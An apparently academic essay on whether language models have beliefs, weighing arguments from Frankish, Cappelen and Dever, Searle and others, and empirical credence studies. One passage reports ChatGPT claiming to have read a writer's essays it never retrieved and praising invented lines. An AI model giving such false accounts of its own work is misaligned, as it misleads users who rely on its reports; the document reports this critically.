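2. Language models have no desires.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

Interpretationists, among others, accept the first premise. Some philosophers, including Butlin and Viebahn, think that nothing is good or bad for a language model, and this view supports the second premise.

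Frankish accepts something like the first premise and much of the reasoning behind the second, but he doesn't draw the conclusion. He applied Dennett's predictive test for beliefs to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, by asking it about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also said that a woman named Sally, who wanted to see where her favourite author Balzac was married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks the only way to predict all these answers was to credit the model with the belief that Balzac was married there. The model was not perfectly consistent, since in another trial it said Paris.

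A chatbot's beliefs alone don't explain why it answers a question. Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs. It doesn't have to feed itself, reproduce, or get along with anyone, so it has no reason to want to inform or comfort people. He compares it with a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game. In the same way, he argues, a chatbot wants to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text and has to produce responses that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this view, chatbots have millions of beliefs and a single desire, and they don't assert, advise or warn when they say things.

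A critic might say that such a system has beliefs only about sentences, for example that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" would be a good move. Frankish suspects that attributing beliefs about the world to the system would predict the same behaviour, which on his approach makes the two descriptions different ways of saying the same thing. A better answer is that if the rules of the game require a good move to be true, then whether this sentence is a good move depends on where Balzac was married. A player that keeps track of good moves must therefore keep track of that too.

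So even a plain chatbot may have as much desire as the first premise requires, and agents have more. Frankish was writing about systems that only produce text, and he says we credit people with many desires because their talk is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour. We can predict what a coding agent does far better by supposing that it wants its tests to pass than by supposing that it wants to chat. Like a chatbot, the agent has no needs, but Frankish attributes a desire to the chess computer, which has none either.

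Butlin sets a higher standard, according to Millière and Buckner. He counts many of these systems as agents, because they can learn to choose outputs for what those outputs help achieve over several steps. But he thinks most of them have no desires, because desires must play a part in practical reasoning and belong to a coherent set of goals that the system has acquired through learning. In most cases, designers have specified the goals instead.

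Cappelen and Dever answer that children get many of their interests from their parents, and the interests are still the children's own. This seems fair as a point about where goals come from. But children later drop some of the goals their parents gave them and weigh the rest against one another, which is closer to what Butlin asks for. Cappelen and Dever also point out that ChatGPT, given a chess position and asked to choose between playing to win and playing to lose, can choose and then play accordingly. This is a modest example of picking a goal, since the user set the alternatives.

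Another argument for the second premise is that desire requires pleasure, which machines cannot feel. Cappelen and Dever reply that Josh may want to run another fifty-kilometre race and take no pleasure in the thought of having done it. But Josh has enjoyed plenty of other things, so his case shows only that a person can have one joyless desire, not that a creature incapable of any enjoyment could have desires. They suggest, more convincingly, that pleasure matters to desire because it moves people to act, and that something else might do this in a machine.

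The objection depends mainly on its second premise, that language models lack desires, and on what "desire" means there. The first premise, that beliefs require desires, only needs something that combines with beliefs to produce action, and an agent's goals do that. If critics mean something richer, such as goals that matter to the system or that it has made its own, they may well be right that models lack it, but the first premise doesn't say that beliefs require it.

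### No experience

Some critics think that belief requires experience. If they are right and language models have no experiences, then the models have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who writes that AI tools do not think, and that AI models imitate the products of human intelligence without the conscious thoughts and feelings behind them. They also quote John Searle, who gives his own thirst as an example of a genuine mental state and says that a conscious feeling makes it true that he is thirsty.

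The objection from consciousness is the only one that Cappelen and Dever decline to answer. They say at the start of the book that they will not discuss consciousness, partly because the subject is too hard to cover in less than a whole book and partly because they doubt that the word picks out a single thing. They add that scientists have learned a lot about belief and planning in animals without first deciding which animals are conscious.

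The remark about animals comes closest to a reply, but it does not separate belief from experience. Most people think that the animals that most readily seem to have beliefs, such as cats and crows, also have feelings. Research on them could go well for that reason.

Inga is a better example because she believes that the museum is on 53rd Street while she is in a dreamless sleep, when she has no experience of believing it. Even when she is awake, the belief has no distinctive feeling as thirst does, so Searle's example makes belief look more closely tied to experience than it is. A defender of the objection can retreat to the claim that a believer must be capable of experience at some time, or that a belief must be able to become conscious. But then we need a reason to think that this capacity is part of what belief is, and not just something that believers have had up to now.

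One could argue that language models lack beliefs because they don't feel the discomfort that people usually feel when they meet evidence against their beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* mentions an account on which this discomfort is part of the nature of belief. The paper uses the account to illustrate how hard it is to know which features of human beliefs are essential to belief and which are only human. It seems clear that a woman who, after an injury, no longer minded being wrong but corrected her mistakes exactly as before would still have beliefs. If she lost all her other feelings too, it would be less clear, and philosophers' intuitions differ.

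Schwitzgebel counts feelings among the dispositions that make up a belief, but he would still treat a model without feelings as a borderline case at best. This is weaker than the objection's conclusion that such a model lacks beliefs.

It would also be difficult to establish whether models feel anything. A model's own reports are little help. Models learn from text full of people describing their feelings, and *Deflating Deflationism* argues that this plausibly fully explains why they produce similar descriptions. That explanation competes with the suggestion that the model has the feelings. The paper argues that the same objection works less well against reasoning and belief, because predicting the next word of an argument is partly a logical task, so a network might learn to reason by learning to predict.

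These arguments therefore depend almost entirely on the premise that belief requires experience, which is their least well supported premise. People who find it obvious may be thinking about minds in general rather than belief in particular. If so, they could conclude that a model has beliefs but no mind worth caring about, rather than that it lacks beliefs.

### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way in which thoughts, sentences and pictures are about things. Cappelen and Dever report a distinction that Searle drew in 1992 with three remarks about thirst. When Searle says that he is thirsty, he is describing a state that is about drinking in its own right. If he says that his lawn is thirsty, he is speaking figuratively. The French for "I am very thirsty" is really about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.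 The objection is that a model has only the derived kind:

1. A believer's states must be about things in their own right.
2. A language model's states are about things only because people use the words that the model handles.
3. So a language model has no beliefs.

Emma Borg accepts that language models' outputs are meaningful but thinks the models lack original intentionality. She concludes that it may make no sense to say that they understand or think. Bender and Koller go further and deny that models grasp meaning at all.

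Two thought experiments support the sceptics. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese receives questions in Chinese and uses a rule book in his own language to find out which symbols to send back. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it, so following rules for handling symbols does not seem to be enough for understanding. Bender and Koller's octopus listens in on two people through an underwater cable and learns from patterns in their messages to predict how one will reply to the other. It could not pick out the things they discuss if it saw them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has learned the form of English without the meaning.

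Cappelen and Dever make the usual externalist reply that Putnam could talk about elms without being able to pick one out. They also give these thought experiments very little weight. They argue that hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and think it understands their questions, while the evidence on the other side is only a few theorists' reactions to a strange and sparsely described case.

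The point about elms is a good one, but counting users does not answer Searle's Chinese room argument. The people outside the room also think they are dealing with someone who understands Chinese, and the story is meant to show that they could all be wrong, however many of them there are.

A better response to Searle's Chinese room is that the man is only one part of the system. We can't infer from his ignorance that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese, any more than we can infer from one neuron's ignorance that a brain doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. But the thought experiment is persuasive partly because it doesn't specify the rules. If the book only pairs questions with answers, the room is like Block's table of conversations, and most people will agree that it has no beliefs. If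 the rules build up a record of where things are and use it in every answer, as the Othello network does with its board, it is much harder to be sure.

Cappelen and Dever answer the argument about derived intentionality with the example of Alex, who thinks to herself that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned words from other people, and those words already had meanings. The content of her thought is therefore borrowed, but it is still her belief. Even beliefs she forms by seeing may get their content from outside her, because evolution shaped her eyes to represent certain things. They argue that if borrowed content doesn't stop Alex from having beliefs, it can't stop a model from having them either.

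The comparison is only partly fair. It shows that the content of a belief can come from elsewhere, which externalists already held, but Searle insisted that his distinction has nothing to do with externalism. He might mean that if everyone except Alex disappeared, Alex would still believe that quarks come in three colours, whereas ink marks in French would mean nothing, or at least there would be nobody left for them to mean anything to. Cappelen and Dever complain that Searle never says clearly what makes content intrinsic, but the marks' content surely fails to be intrinsic partly because it depends on a reader.

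A model's states may not depend on readers in this way. If training gave a state inside the network the function of tracking where the museum is, the state keeps that function whether or not anyone reads the answer, just as a frog's state would still be about flies if every biologist died. A coding agent's notes to itself also guide what it does next even when no person reads them. So if "borrowed" means dependent on readers, the second premise is false on a teleosemantic account. If it only means that the content came from other people, the second premise is true, but Alex is a counterexample to the first. The objection needs one meaning of "borrowed" on which both premises are true, and neither Searle nor Borg has clearly provided one.

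### Many lacks at once

Cappelen and Dever consider the features that language models lack one at a time, which is a problem even if each comparison with people is fair. Some people cannot see, some cannot move, some cannot form new memories, and some take little pleasure in anything. All of them have beliefs, so none of those abilities is necessary for belief. But no human being lacks all of them at once, so the human cases don't show whether something that does could have beliefs.

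Belief may depend on having enough of a range of features, with no single one essential. Cappelen and Dever use a list of this kind for desire, taken from an encyclopedia article by Tim Schroeder. A state counts as a desire if it has enough of the features that desires typically have, such as leading to action, bringing pleasure and attracting attention. A critic who thinks of belief in the same way could accept all of Cappelen and Dever's replies and still hold that a plain chatbot lacks too many of the relevant features.

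Shanahan says that people understand and trust one another because they share a way of life that models lack. Cappelen and Dever answer that no way of life is common to all human beings, and that people who live very differently from the majority can think and speak. This is true, but even a hermit eats and sleeps, grew up among people, and learned to talk from someone who was looking at the same things.

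A combined objection of this kind is better than any of the separate ones, but it weakens as engineers add abilities, because an agent that can search, keep notes, pursue a goal and check its results lacks less than a chatbot did in 2022. The objection also suggests that having beliefs is a matter of degree, which is how Shanahan now presents his own view.

### Which objections would also block predication

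Someone who doubts that language models have beliefs might still accept that the models' outputs can be true or false. Whether she can hold both views depends on how the TF-Hypothesis connects predication with judgement.

If the user's judgement is enough for predication, most of the objections do not rule it out. SmartCredit cannot check its verdict on Lucie or learn from the outcome, and it has no desires and presumably no feelings. It can still put her in the wrong group, and the loan officer can still judge on that basis that she is high risk. Frankish similarly holds that chatbots can say that Balzac was married in Berdychiv without informing anyone of it. On Soames's account, most predication is automatic and unconscious, so a lack of experience would not prevent it.

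When a model works alone, no user makes the judgement, and the objections matter more. Shanahan writes that the bare model "is not in the business of making judgements". If that were true of whole systems too, a coding agent's private notes would not predicate anything. But the objections about contact, learning and desire are weakest for such agents, because a working agent checks its results, revises its notes and has a goal. The objection from experience would block predication only if judgement required feeling, and then it would also count against the wasp, unless wasps feel something.

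Bender and Koller's objection is different because it denies that the model's words have the relevant content. If a model's word "Lucie" refers to nobody, neither a loan officer nor anyone else can make the output a claim about her by judging it to be one, though the officer may still treat it as a sign. The milder objection, that the meaning is real but borrowed, does not prevent the output from being a claim, because a sentence in Otto's notebook also has only borrowed meaning, yet it is false if the museum has moved.

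## Arguing from what models do to what they believe

Answering the objections to machine belief does not show that any machine has beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever also offer a positive argument, which starts from what any chatbot user can notice. They conclude that ChatGPT can know, believe and want things, make plans and carry them out. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis because they think these abilities support one another, which makes it hard to accept some and reject the rest.

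### From an answer to a belief

The argument has two premises. The observation premise is that language models understand questions and answer them. The network premise is that mental abilities are connected, so that finding one is good evidence of others. Suppose a tourist asks an assistant where the Museum of Modern Art is, and it tells him that the museum is on 53rd Street. The argument then runs as follows:

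1. The assistant understood the question, so it knows what the English words mean and how they combine.
2. It answered correctly, and it reliably answers many other questions about New York's museums, so it knows things about them, including where this one is.
3. Whatever it knows, it believes, so it believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.
4. Answering a question is a speech act, and a speech act is an action.
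5. Actions come from intentions, so the assistant intended to tell the tourist where the museum is.
6. Anything with an intention has the goal of carrying it out.
7. The assistant chose a reply that served this goal, so it can reason.

The third step introduces belief. The second requires reliable answers to varied questions, because one right answer could be luck. The steps about action also matter. Beliefs guide action, so the case for them is stronger where there are actions to guide.

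Cappelen and Dever insist that these are inferences from evidence, not definitions. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, so Block's table of conversations is a problem for them if it could play that role without believing anything. Cappelen and Dever instead treat answering questions as evidence of belief. They compare themselves to someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand and concludes that he is the murderer. Jones could be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt.

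The comparison with Jones, who is found holding a knife over a body, works against thought experiments about machines that nobody can build, but less well against a more ordinary worry. How strongly the knife suggests that Jones is guilty depends on how often innocent people stand over bodies holding knives, and if he is on a film set it is very weak evidence. Similarly, training a network on an enormous amount of human writing teaches it to produce the sentences that people with beliefs produce, so it is reasonable to ask whether it would produce them without having beliefs.

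Cappelen and Dever also decline to start from a theory of belief. A biologist who wants to learn about frogs finds some to study without first settling what makes something a frog. People find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by having Mandarin speakers talk to her, without consulting a theory of language. This seems a sensible way to begin, and the argument then doesn't depend on any one account of belief. But researchers sometimes discover that one of their starting examples does not belong. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues mention kelp, which looks like a plant but turned out not to be one.

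Cappelen and Dever leave out consciousness because they think researchers can study belief and planning without it. Their method makes this hard to maintain. When critics say that desire requires pleasure, one of Cappelen and Dever's replies is that models must then feel pleasure, since there is good evidence that they have desires. The same reply to a critic who says that belief requires experience would imply that models are conscious. To leave consciousness out, they have to deny that belief requires experience, which is a claim about the nature of belief.

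### Do people mean it when they say that a chatbot answered?

Cappelen and Dever expect three kinds of opponent. A reductionist denies that models understand or answer anything. An atomist grants that they answer questions but denies that they must therefore know or believe anything. A humanist accepts that mental abilities are connected but thinks models are too unlike people to have the sophisticated abilities, usually because they lack a body, desires or something else people have.

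They reply to the reductionist that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They would put the success rate well above 99%, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a neighbour has none. On this view, the fact that a vast number of people have judged that chatbots understand them is strong evidence that chatbots do.

That record comes almost entirely from easy cases. A shopkeeper who has only ever been handed genuine banknotes has not shown that she can spot a forgery. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a long conversation was a person. The main exception that Cappelen and Dever discuss is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. They point out that it did not fool people for long, and that a company vice-president who was typing to it by mistake lost patience after four of its sentences.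 But ELIZA was a crude imitation, and seeing through it is little evidence that people would see through a good one.

What people are told about a model also influences their judgement of it, so that judgement is not simply a response to what the model does. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that how a model is presented changes which abilities people think it has.

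One could also resist the observation premise by saying that users speak loosely. Someone who says that dinner will be ready in an hour does not mean exactly 3,600 seconds, and someone who says that her refrigerator is angry with her means that the ice machine has stopped. Cappelen and Dever propose several tests for loose speech. If a friend asks whether the refrigerator can really be angry, its owner will take the remark back. If a friend asks a tourist whether ChatGPT really told him how to get to the museum, the tourist will say yes and repeat the directions. People can say that dinner will be ready in roughly an hour, but "Claude roughly answered my question" means that Claude gave a vague answer, not that it fell short of answering. People can also use one verb for a person and a model, as in "Simon and ChatGPT both answered the question", although nobody is speaking loosely about Simon.

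These tests are good evidence that "answered" is literal, but a literal use need not imply a mind. The tourist could say that his guide and the museum's website both told him the address, and if his friend asked whether the website really told him, he would say yes. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, notice something similar about "find". Ezra Klein wrote that GPT-5 had found him almost a dozen camps for his children, and they point out that people also say a test or a search found something. Following Searle, they call this metaphorical. It may be simpler to say that some verbs apply literally both to people and to things without minds.

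"Understood" is more demanding, because few people would say a website understood their question. So the observation premise depends mainly on whether people seriously think models understand, and whether they are right. There is little evidence on what people seriously think. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), researchers have not systematically investigated whether people who call chatbots conscious believe it or are only going along with a way of talking. The same question arises about understanding.

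On another view, users are pretending. The philosopher Kendall Walton explained some games of make-believe by their props. If leaves are the cups at a children's tea party, pouring water on a leaf makes it true in the game that a cup is full. Mallory applied this to chatbots in 2023. The text on the screen is the prop, and when it appears, users make believe that someone has said it. Cappelen and Dever answer that people generally know when they are pretending, and that they get tired of it and stop. People can also change the rules of a pretence, as when a broom stops being a horse and becomes a dragon, but nobody using a chatbot decides that today the museum sentence will count as a question about Hitchcock.

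The point about changing the rules is weaker than it looks, because someone reading a novel can't decide what its sentences mean either. But the tourist really walks to 53rd Street, while the children only pretend to drink from the leaves. A defender of the pretence view can say that the tourist believes the information and only pretends that someone gave it to him. That may well be true of some users, but if others sincerely say they are not pretending, there is little reason to correct them.

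### "Just autocomplete"

Reductionists often argue from how the technology works, saying that a chatbot is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy, a broader version of the redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call the same habit "Justaism". They complain that people who dismiss models in this way neither say which crucial abilities the models lack nor support the claim that they lack them.

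A more careful sceptic adds that predicting text explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering, the sceptic has admitted that models do these things, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he was trying to prove. But they overlook that the sceptic could mean only the text a model produces, which both sides can observe, and argue that if prediction explains all of it, there is no need to suppose that the model understands anything.

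*Deflating Deflationism* has a better reply to this version. The argument works only if the two explanations, prediction and belief, compete and prediction is the better one. They often do not compete. A neuroscientist might explain Inga's walk to the museum by what happened in her neurons, and it would still be true that she went because she believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Prediction is also not obviously the better explanation. It is simpler, but simplicity decides the matter only when two explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next token" fits whatever a model writes, so it doesn't help anyone predict which questions the model will get right. If we say that the model believes the museum is on 53rd Street, we can predict that it will rely on that address in its other answers.

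The comparison with neurons helps only if the model has something for a belief explanation to describe. Nobody doubts that Inga has beliefs, so nobody expects neuroscience to replace explanations that appeal to them, but whether a model has beliefs is the question in dispute. Grzankowski and colleagues have therefore removed a bad reason for denying that models have beliefs, as they intended, but the case that models do have them must rest on how well attributing beliefs to models predicts what they do.

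### Answering, knowing and believing

Cappelen and Dever describe an atomist, Adam, who asks Claude for the capital of Spain and accepts that Claude answered his question, but denies that Claude knows the answer. They find this hard to take seriously. Teachers set tests because correct answers show what students know. If Claude does not know that Madrid is the capital, they say, its correct answer looks like an unexplained fluke, and it is unclear how Adam could rely on Claude in future.

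This does not follow. The tourist trusts a good guidebook because the publisher checks the addresses, without thinking the book knows them. Adam could likewise trust Claude because its training favoured correct answers. But a guidebook contains only what somebody put there, whereas an assistant can work out which museums a visitor with two hours and a pushchair could reach from 53rd Street. That sort of success is much harder to explain without knowledge, so the second step becomes more plausible as the questions become more varied.

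Most philosophers accept that people believe whatever they know, though a few doubt it because of cases like the nervous student who gives the right date in an exam but is convinced she is guessing. A bigger problem for the third step is that people use "know" in more than one sense. They say that a phone knows where it is without concluding that it has beliefs about its location. If reliable answers show only that a model knows things as a phone does, the third step fails. If they show knowledge in the full sense, which most philosophers think includes belief, then the argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which needs more support than a comparison with school tests.

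The chain also applies only to correct answers. If the museum has moved, the assistant does not know that the museum is on 53rd Street, yet it would be odd if the assistant's belief disappeared on the day of the move. Cappelen and Dever need another way to account for false beliefs, and they suggest that ChatGPT believes something because training has inclined it to say it. This covers the outdated address, but it may also make everything a chatbot is inclined to say count as a belief, including what it makes up.

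### Invented answers

Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, a question adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had collected absurd answers from GPT-3. ChatGPT replied that Dave Yeates had walked to Calais across the exposed seabed in 1975, in five hours and two minutes. When they asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no, because the Channel is too deep and about 21 miles wide at its narrowest. Hofstadter concluded from answers of this kind that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words and no idea that it was babbling. A critic could add that beliefs have to be reasonably consistent and responsive to reality, and that whatever lay behind these two answers was neither.

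Models have also failed at puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues asked GPT-3 to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks, and about 1% of its plans worked, compared with 78% of people's. ChatGPT could solve the old puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, but it gave the same series of crossings when the boat was big enough to carry everything at once. These failures fit a rival explanation that does make predictions. If a model matches surface patterns in its training text, it will fail when someone slightly changes a familiar problem. Millière and Buckner report that researchers still disagree about whether such shallow pattern matching explains models' successes.

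Cappelen and Dever reply that people do all of this too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up, and answer a question about the capital of Missouri by saying they have been in a helicopter, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs. So critics have to say that models fail too often, too wildly, or at tasks that are too easy.

How often models fail depends on the model. ChatGPT 3.5 already had no trouble with simple block puzzles, and coding agents now carry out much longer plans. The wild answers may come from a strong tendency to supply what people ask for. The question about the Channel presupposes that someone has walked across it, so a system with that tendency had no true answer to give. When Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT to read the river puzzle carefully and not assume that it was the familiar one, it put everything in the boat. Which tasks are easy also depends on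 the system. People, for example, see a hollow mask as a face that sticks out, because their vision works on the assumption that most objects do.

*Deflating Deflationism* gives closer parallels between human and model errors. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is her son. They still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother when the riddle was changed so that the mother was already dead. Models also had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", probably because they received the word as tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", a problem more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

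This is a good answer to anyone who says that beliefs must always be consistent, but it does less to protect the observation premise. As Grzankowski and colleagues accept, when people meet face to face they have much more to go on than conversation. Cappelen and Dever start only from what models say, so strange conversation weakens their case more than it weakens the case that a child has beliefs. Some of their explanations also describe ChatGPT as an inattentive student or as eager to do what people ask, and a critic will accept these only if they already accept that it has a mind.

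Invented answers also count against particular beliefs. Even if ChatGPT had a great many beliefs, it is hard to say it believed that Yeates walked to Calais, since it immediately said no when asked whether anyone could. Being inclined to say something is therefore not enough for believing it. The museum's address is a much better candidate for a belief, provided that the assistant gives the same address when people ask in other ways.

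Stone and Stojnić reopened the dispute in 2026 with a worse example. The writer Amanda Guinzburg had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and published the conversation in June 2025. ChatGPT told her it would judge the essays by reading them, as an editor would. It then called one of them stunning, although it had not retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said it had read every word, and it praised lines she had never written.

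Stone and Stojnić argue that people can call these lines inventions only because ChatGPT's sentences have their ordinary meanings, since gibberish cannot be false. But they think a sentence can have its ordinary meaning, and be true or false, without the program that produced it having a mind, intentions or any understanding of the user.

This is awkward for Cappelen and Dever, because it explains much of what users notice without the rest of the network. Someone who agrees with Stone and Stojnić can accept only that the museum sentence is about the museum, is true and helped the tourist. Guinzburg's conversation also shows how little a model's description of its own thinking proves. Cappelen and Dever quote ChatGPT's assurance that it always aims to give truthful answers, and they count Claude's explanation of how it solved a mathematics problem as some evidence that it reasoned that way.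 The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a lazy editor might bluff like this, and that a bluffer has beliefs. But a competent bluffer would not show invented quotations to the one person certain to know they were false.

### From theory to observation, and the belief gap

In 2021 Cappelen and Dever revised theories of human meaning so that machines could satisfy them. They now think this is the wrong way to find out whether models can talk about the world. People are far surer that they can use the word "Paris" to talk about Paris than of any theory that explains how. Cappelen and Dever want to treat ChatGPT's ability to talk about Paris in the same way, as a fact for theories to explain. On this view, externalists can cite that ability as further support for their theory, instead of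 using the theory to defend the claim that ChatGPT has it.

The two approaches fit together fairly well. The 2021 book already assumed that machines' outputs seem to mean what the corresponding human sentences mean, so we can now establish by observation what the outputs mean and use the earlier theories to explain why. The new book also adds training to the earlier list of possible sources of a machine's functions. Because most of the training text came from people trying to say true things, Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT has acquired the aim of truth. But pretraining gives it that aim only indirectly at best, since it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true.

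Observation does not extend to everything the 2021 book covered. Lucie would not see "high risk" on the bank's screen and think that SmartCredit had understood her. And if a machine had contents that people do not share, people would probably miss them, because they developed their ability to spot minds by dealing with one another.

If the new argument were sound, it would close the belief gap for language models. The TF-Hypothesis requires judgements, and an assistant that believes that the museum is on 53rd Street can presumably judge that it is. But answering a question already takes predication, so a sceptic who denies that the assistant makes judgements will also reject the observation premise. Cappelen and Dever can only reply that what people notice in billions of conversations is better evidence than the sceptic's theory. Those observations are not evidence against the theory, though,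 if "answered" means only what it means when someone says that a website answered her question.

*Deflating Deflationism* offers a more cautious way to argue from behaviour to belief. Grzankowski and colleagues provisionally accept everyday attributions of belief and look for a plausible account of belief with relatively undemanding conditions, such as Fodor's. Such an account may leave out something important about human belief, but they argue that a model that met its conditions would still have a real mental state, though a less rich one than people have, which they call "F-belief".

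F-belief would suit the TF-Hypothesis as well as Schwitzgebel's belief* does, because it too guides action. It also gives the sceptic something to investigate, since researchers can look for F-beliefs inside a network. Cappelen and Dever expect less from looking inside. They point out that if a researcher finds a unit that responds most strongly to pictures of dogs' snouts, "snouts" is the researcher's description, and the network may be sorting the pictures in some other way. That is a reason to check such descriptions against the model's behaviour, but it does not make the search pointless.

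## Testing models for beliefs

Researchers can ask a model about the same thing in many ways and check whether its answers are consistent. This measures the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein, and it matters most to interpretationists. Researchers can also look inside the network for a state that distinguishes truths from falsehoods, which matters most to representationalists. Some have trained models on false claims to see how thoroughly the models absorb them.

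### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of a set of cases involving something uncertain. There were three kinds of case, with 500 of each. The medical cases gave a patient's age, weight, medical history and similar details, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. These cases described what one ordinary player had seen, and the unknown was whether a certain other player was a werewolf. The rest described two conditions in a social science experiment, and the unknown was whether the first would produce a higher average result than the second.

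Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the unknown was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these gave a cutoff, such as screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Others offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not, or said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. These are all the same problem for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2.

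If a model has a degree of belief that the patient is ill, one number between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z. Nobody can observe it, so they estimate it from the answers, assuming that each yes-or-no decision depends on z like this:

logit P(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

They fit α and β separately for each question and require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. When the question asks for a probability, they assume the model's reports scatter around z.

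Suppose that for the question with the 20% cutoff, β is 3 and α is 4.16. These values make the model equally likely to say yes or no when z is 0.2, as the instruction requires. If a patient's z is 0.3, logit(z) is about −0.85, the right-hand side is about 1.62, and the model will recommend screening about 83% of the time. If z is 0.1, it will recommend screening about 8% of the time. An observer who has estimated z from the model's answers to other questions can therefore predict its answer to this one.

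Smolin and Wilder did this for cases they had not used to fit the formula. They estimated z from the three likelihood questions and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made almost no difference to the predictions.

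Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher z to say yes when the decision was framed as a bet than when it was framed as a cutoff, though both should have led to the same choice. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have something like a degree of belief but do not reliably turn it into the same decision, much as two people can agree about which day was colder and disagree about when to wear a coat. The strongest models showed very little sensitivity to wording.

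In a more demanding test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of describing a decision and predicted answers to the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the remaining one. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the description and the domain were new, which makes it less likely that the formula had only picked up quirks of particular prompts.

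For an interpretationist, this is about the best evidence of belief that such a test could give, because attributing one degree of belief predicts a wide range of behaviour. It also weakens the worry about instability, at least for strong models. But the unknowns all had yes-or-no answers, and each decision stood alone, so no early belief had to guide later steps in a long task. The models also had the relevant facts in front of them each time. The test therefore concerns estimates that a model forms on the spot, not stored beliefs like Inga's about the museum.

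Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The sceptic could point to SmartCredit, which would pass the test perfectly if the bank let its staff change the cutoff, because it would calculate one risk for Lucie and compare it with whichever cutoff they chose. An interpretationist can reply that nobody can explain a language model's answers as briefly as arithmetic explains SmartCredit's. A representationalist will want to know what in the network corresponds to z.

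### Is a reported probability a degree of belief?

Philosophers call degrees of belief credences. The easiest way to find out someone's credence is to ask. For the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Keeling and Street had questioned this and other methods in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). They thought it plausible that models have credences, though the evidence was inconclusive, but worried that researchers' ways of measuring them might be unreliable even if they do.

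When a model reports 75% confidence, software has sampled that number from several possible numbers. One remedy is to ask a question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers may infer that its credence is about 95%. But the count depends partly on a setting called temperature. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two possible answers have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, but 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The user chooses the temperature, and a model's credence can hardly depend on that choice.

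Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by sampling from all the tokens at the training temperature, usually 1. They still see no reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. One reason to doubt the match is that someone who is 70% sure it will rain, and has to answer yes or no, will say yes every time.

Researchers can also read the probabilities of the tokens directly, but credences concern propositions, not tokens. Suppose that in reply to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, other ways of agreeing 0.10, ways of saying no 0.15, and "probably" 0.12, with the rest going to irrelevant words. Its credence might be 0.60, or 0.70 if we add the other ways of agreeing, or about 0.82 (0.70 / 0.85) if we count only the tokens that agree or disagree. None of these figures accounts for "probably", and rewording the question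 could change all of them.

Smolin and Wilder's method avoids several of these problems. They do not treat any single answer as the belief, and they sampled at temperature 1. They assume that reported probabilities are centred on z, so the scale comes from the model's reports. But the strongest model's decisions changed from no to yes near the instructed cutoff on that same scale, as one would expect if its reports expressed the number that guided its decisions.

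That does not fully answer Keeling and Street, who ask about credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour. Economists often use "credence" for something they calculate from a person's choices, without supposing that it corresponds to anything in her head. Smolin and Wilder's z could be a credence in either sense.

### Saying something else under pressure

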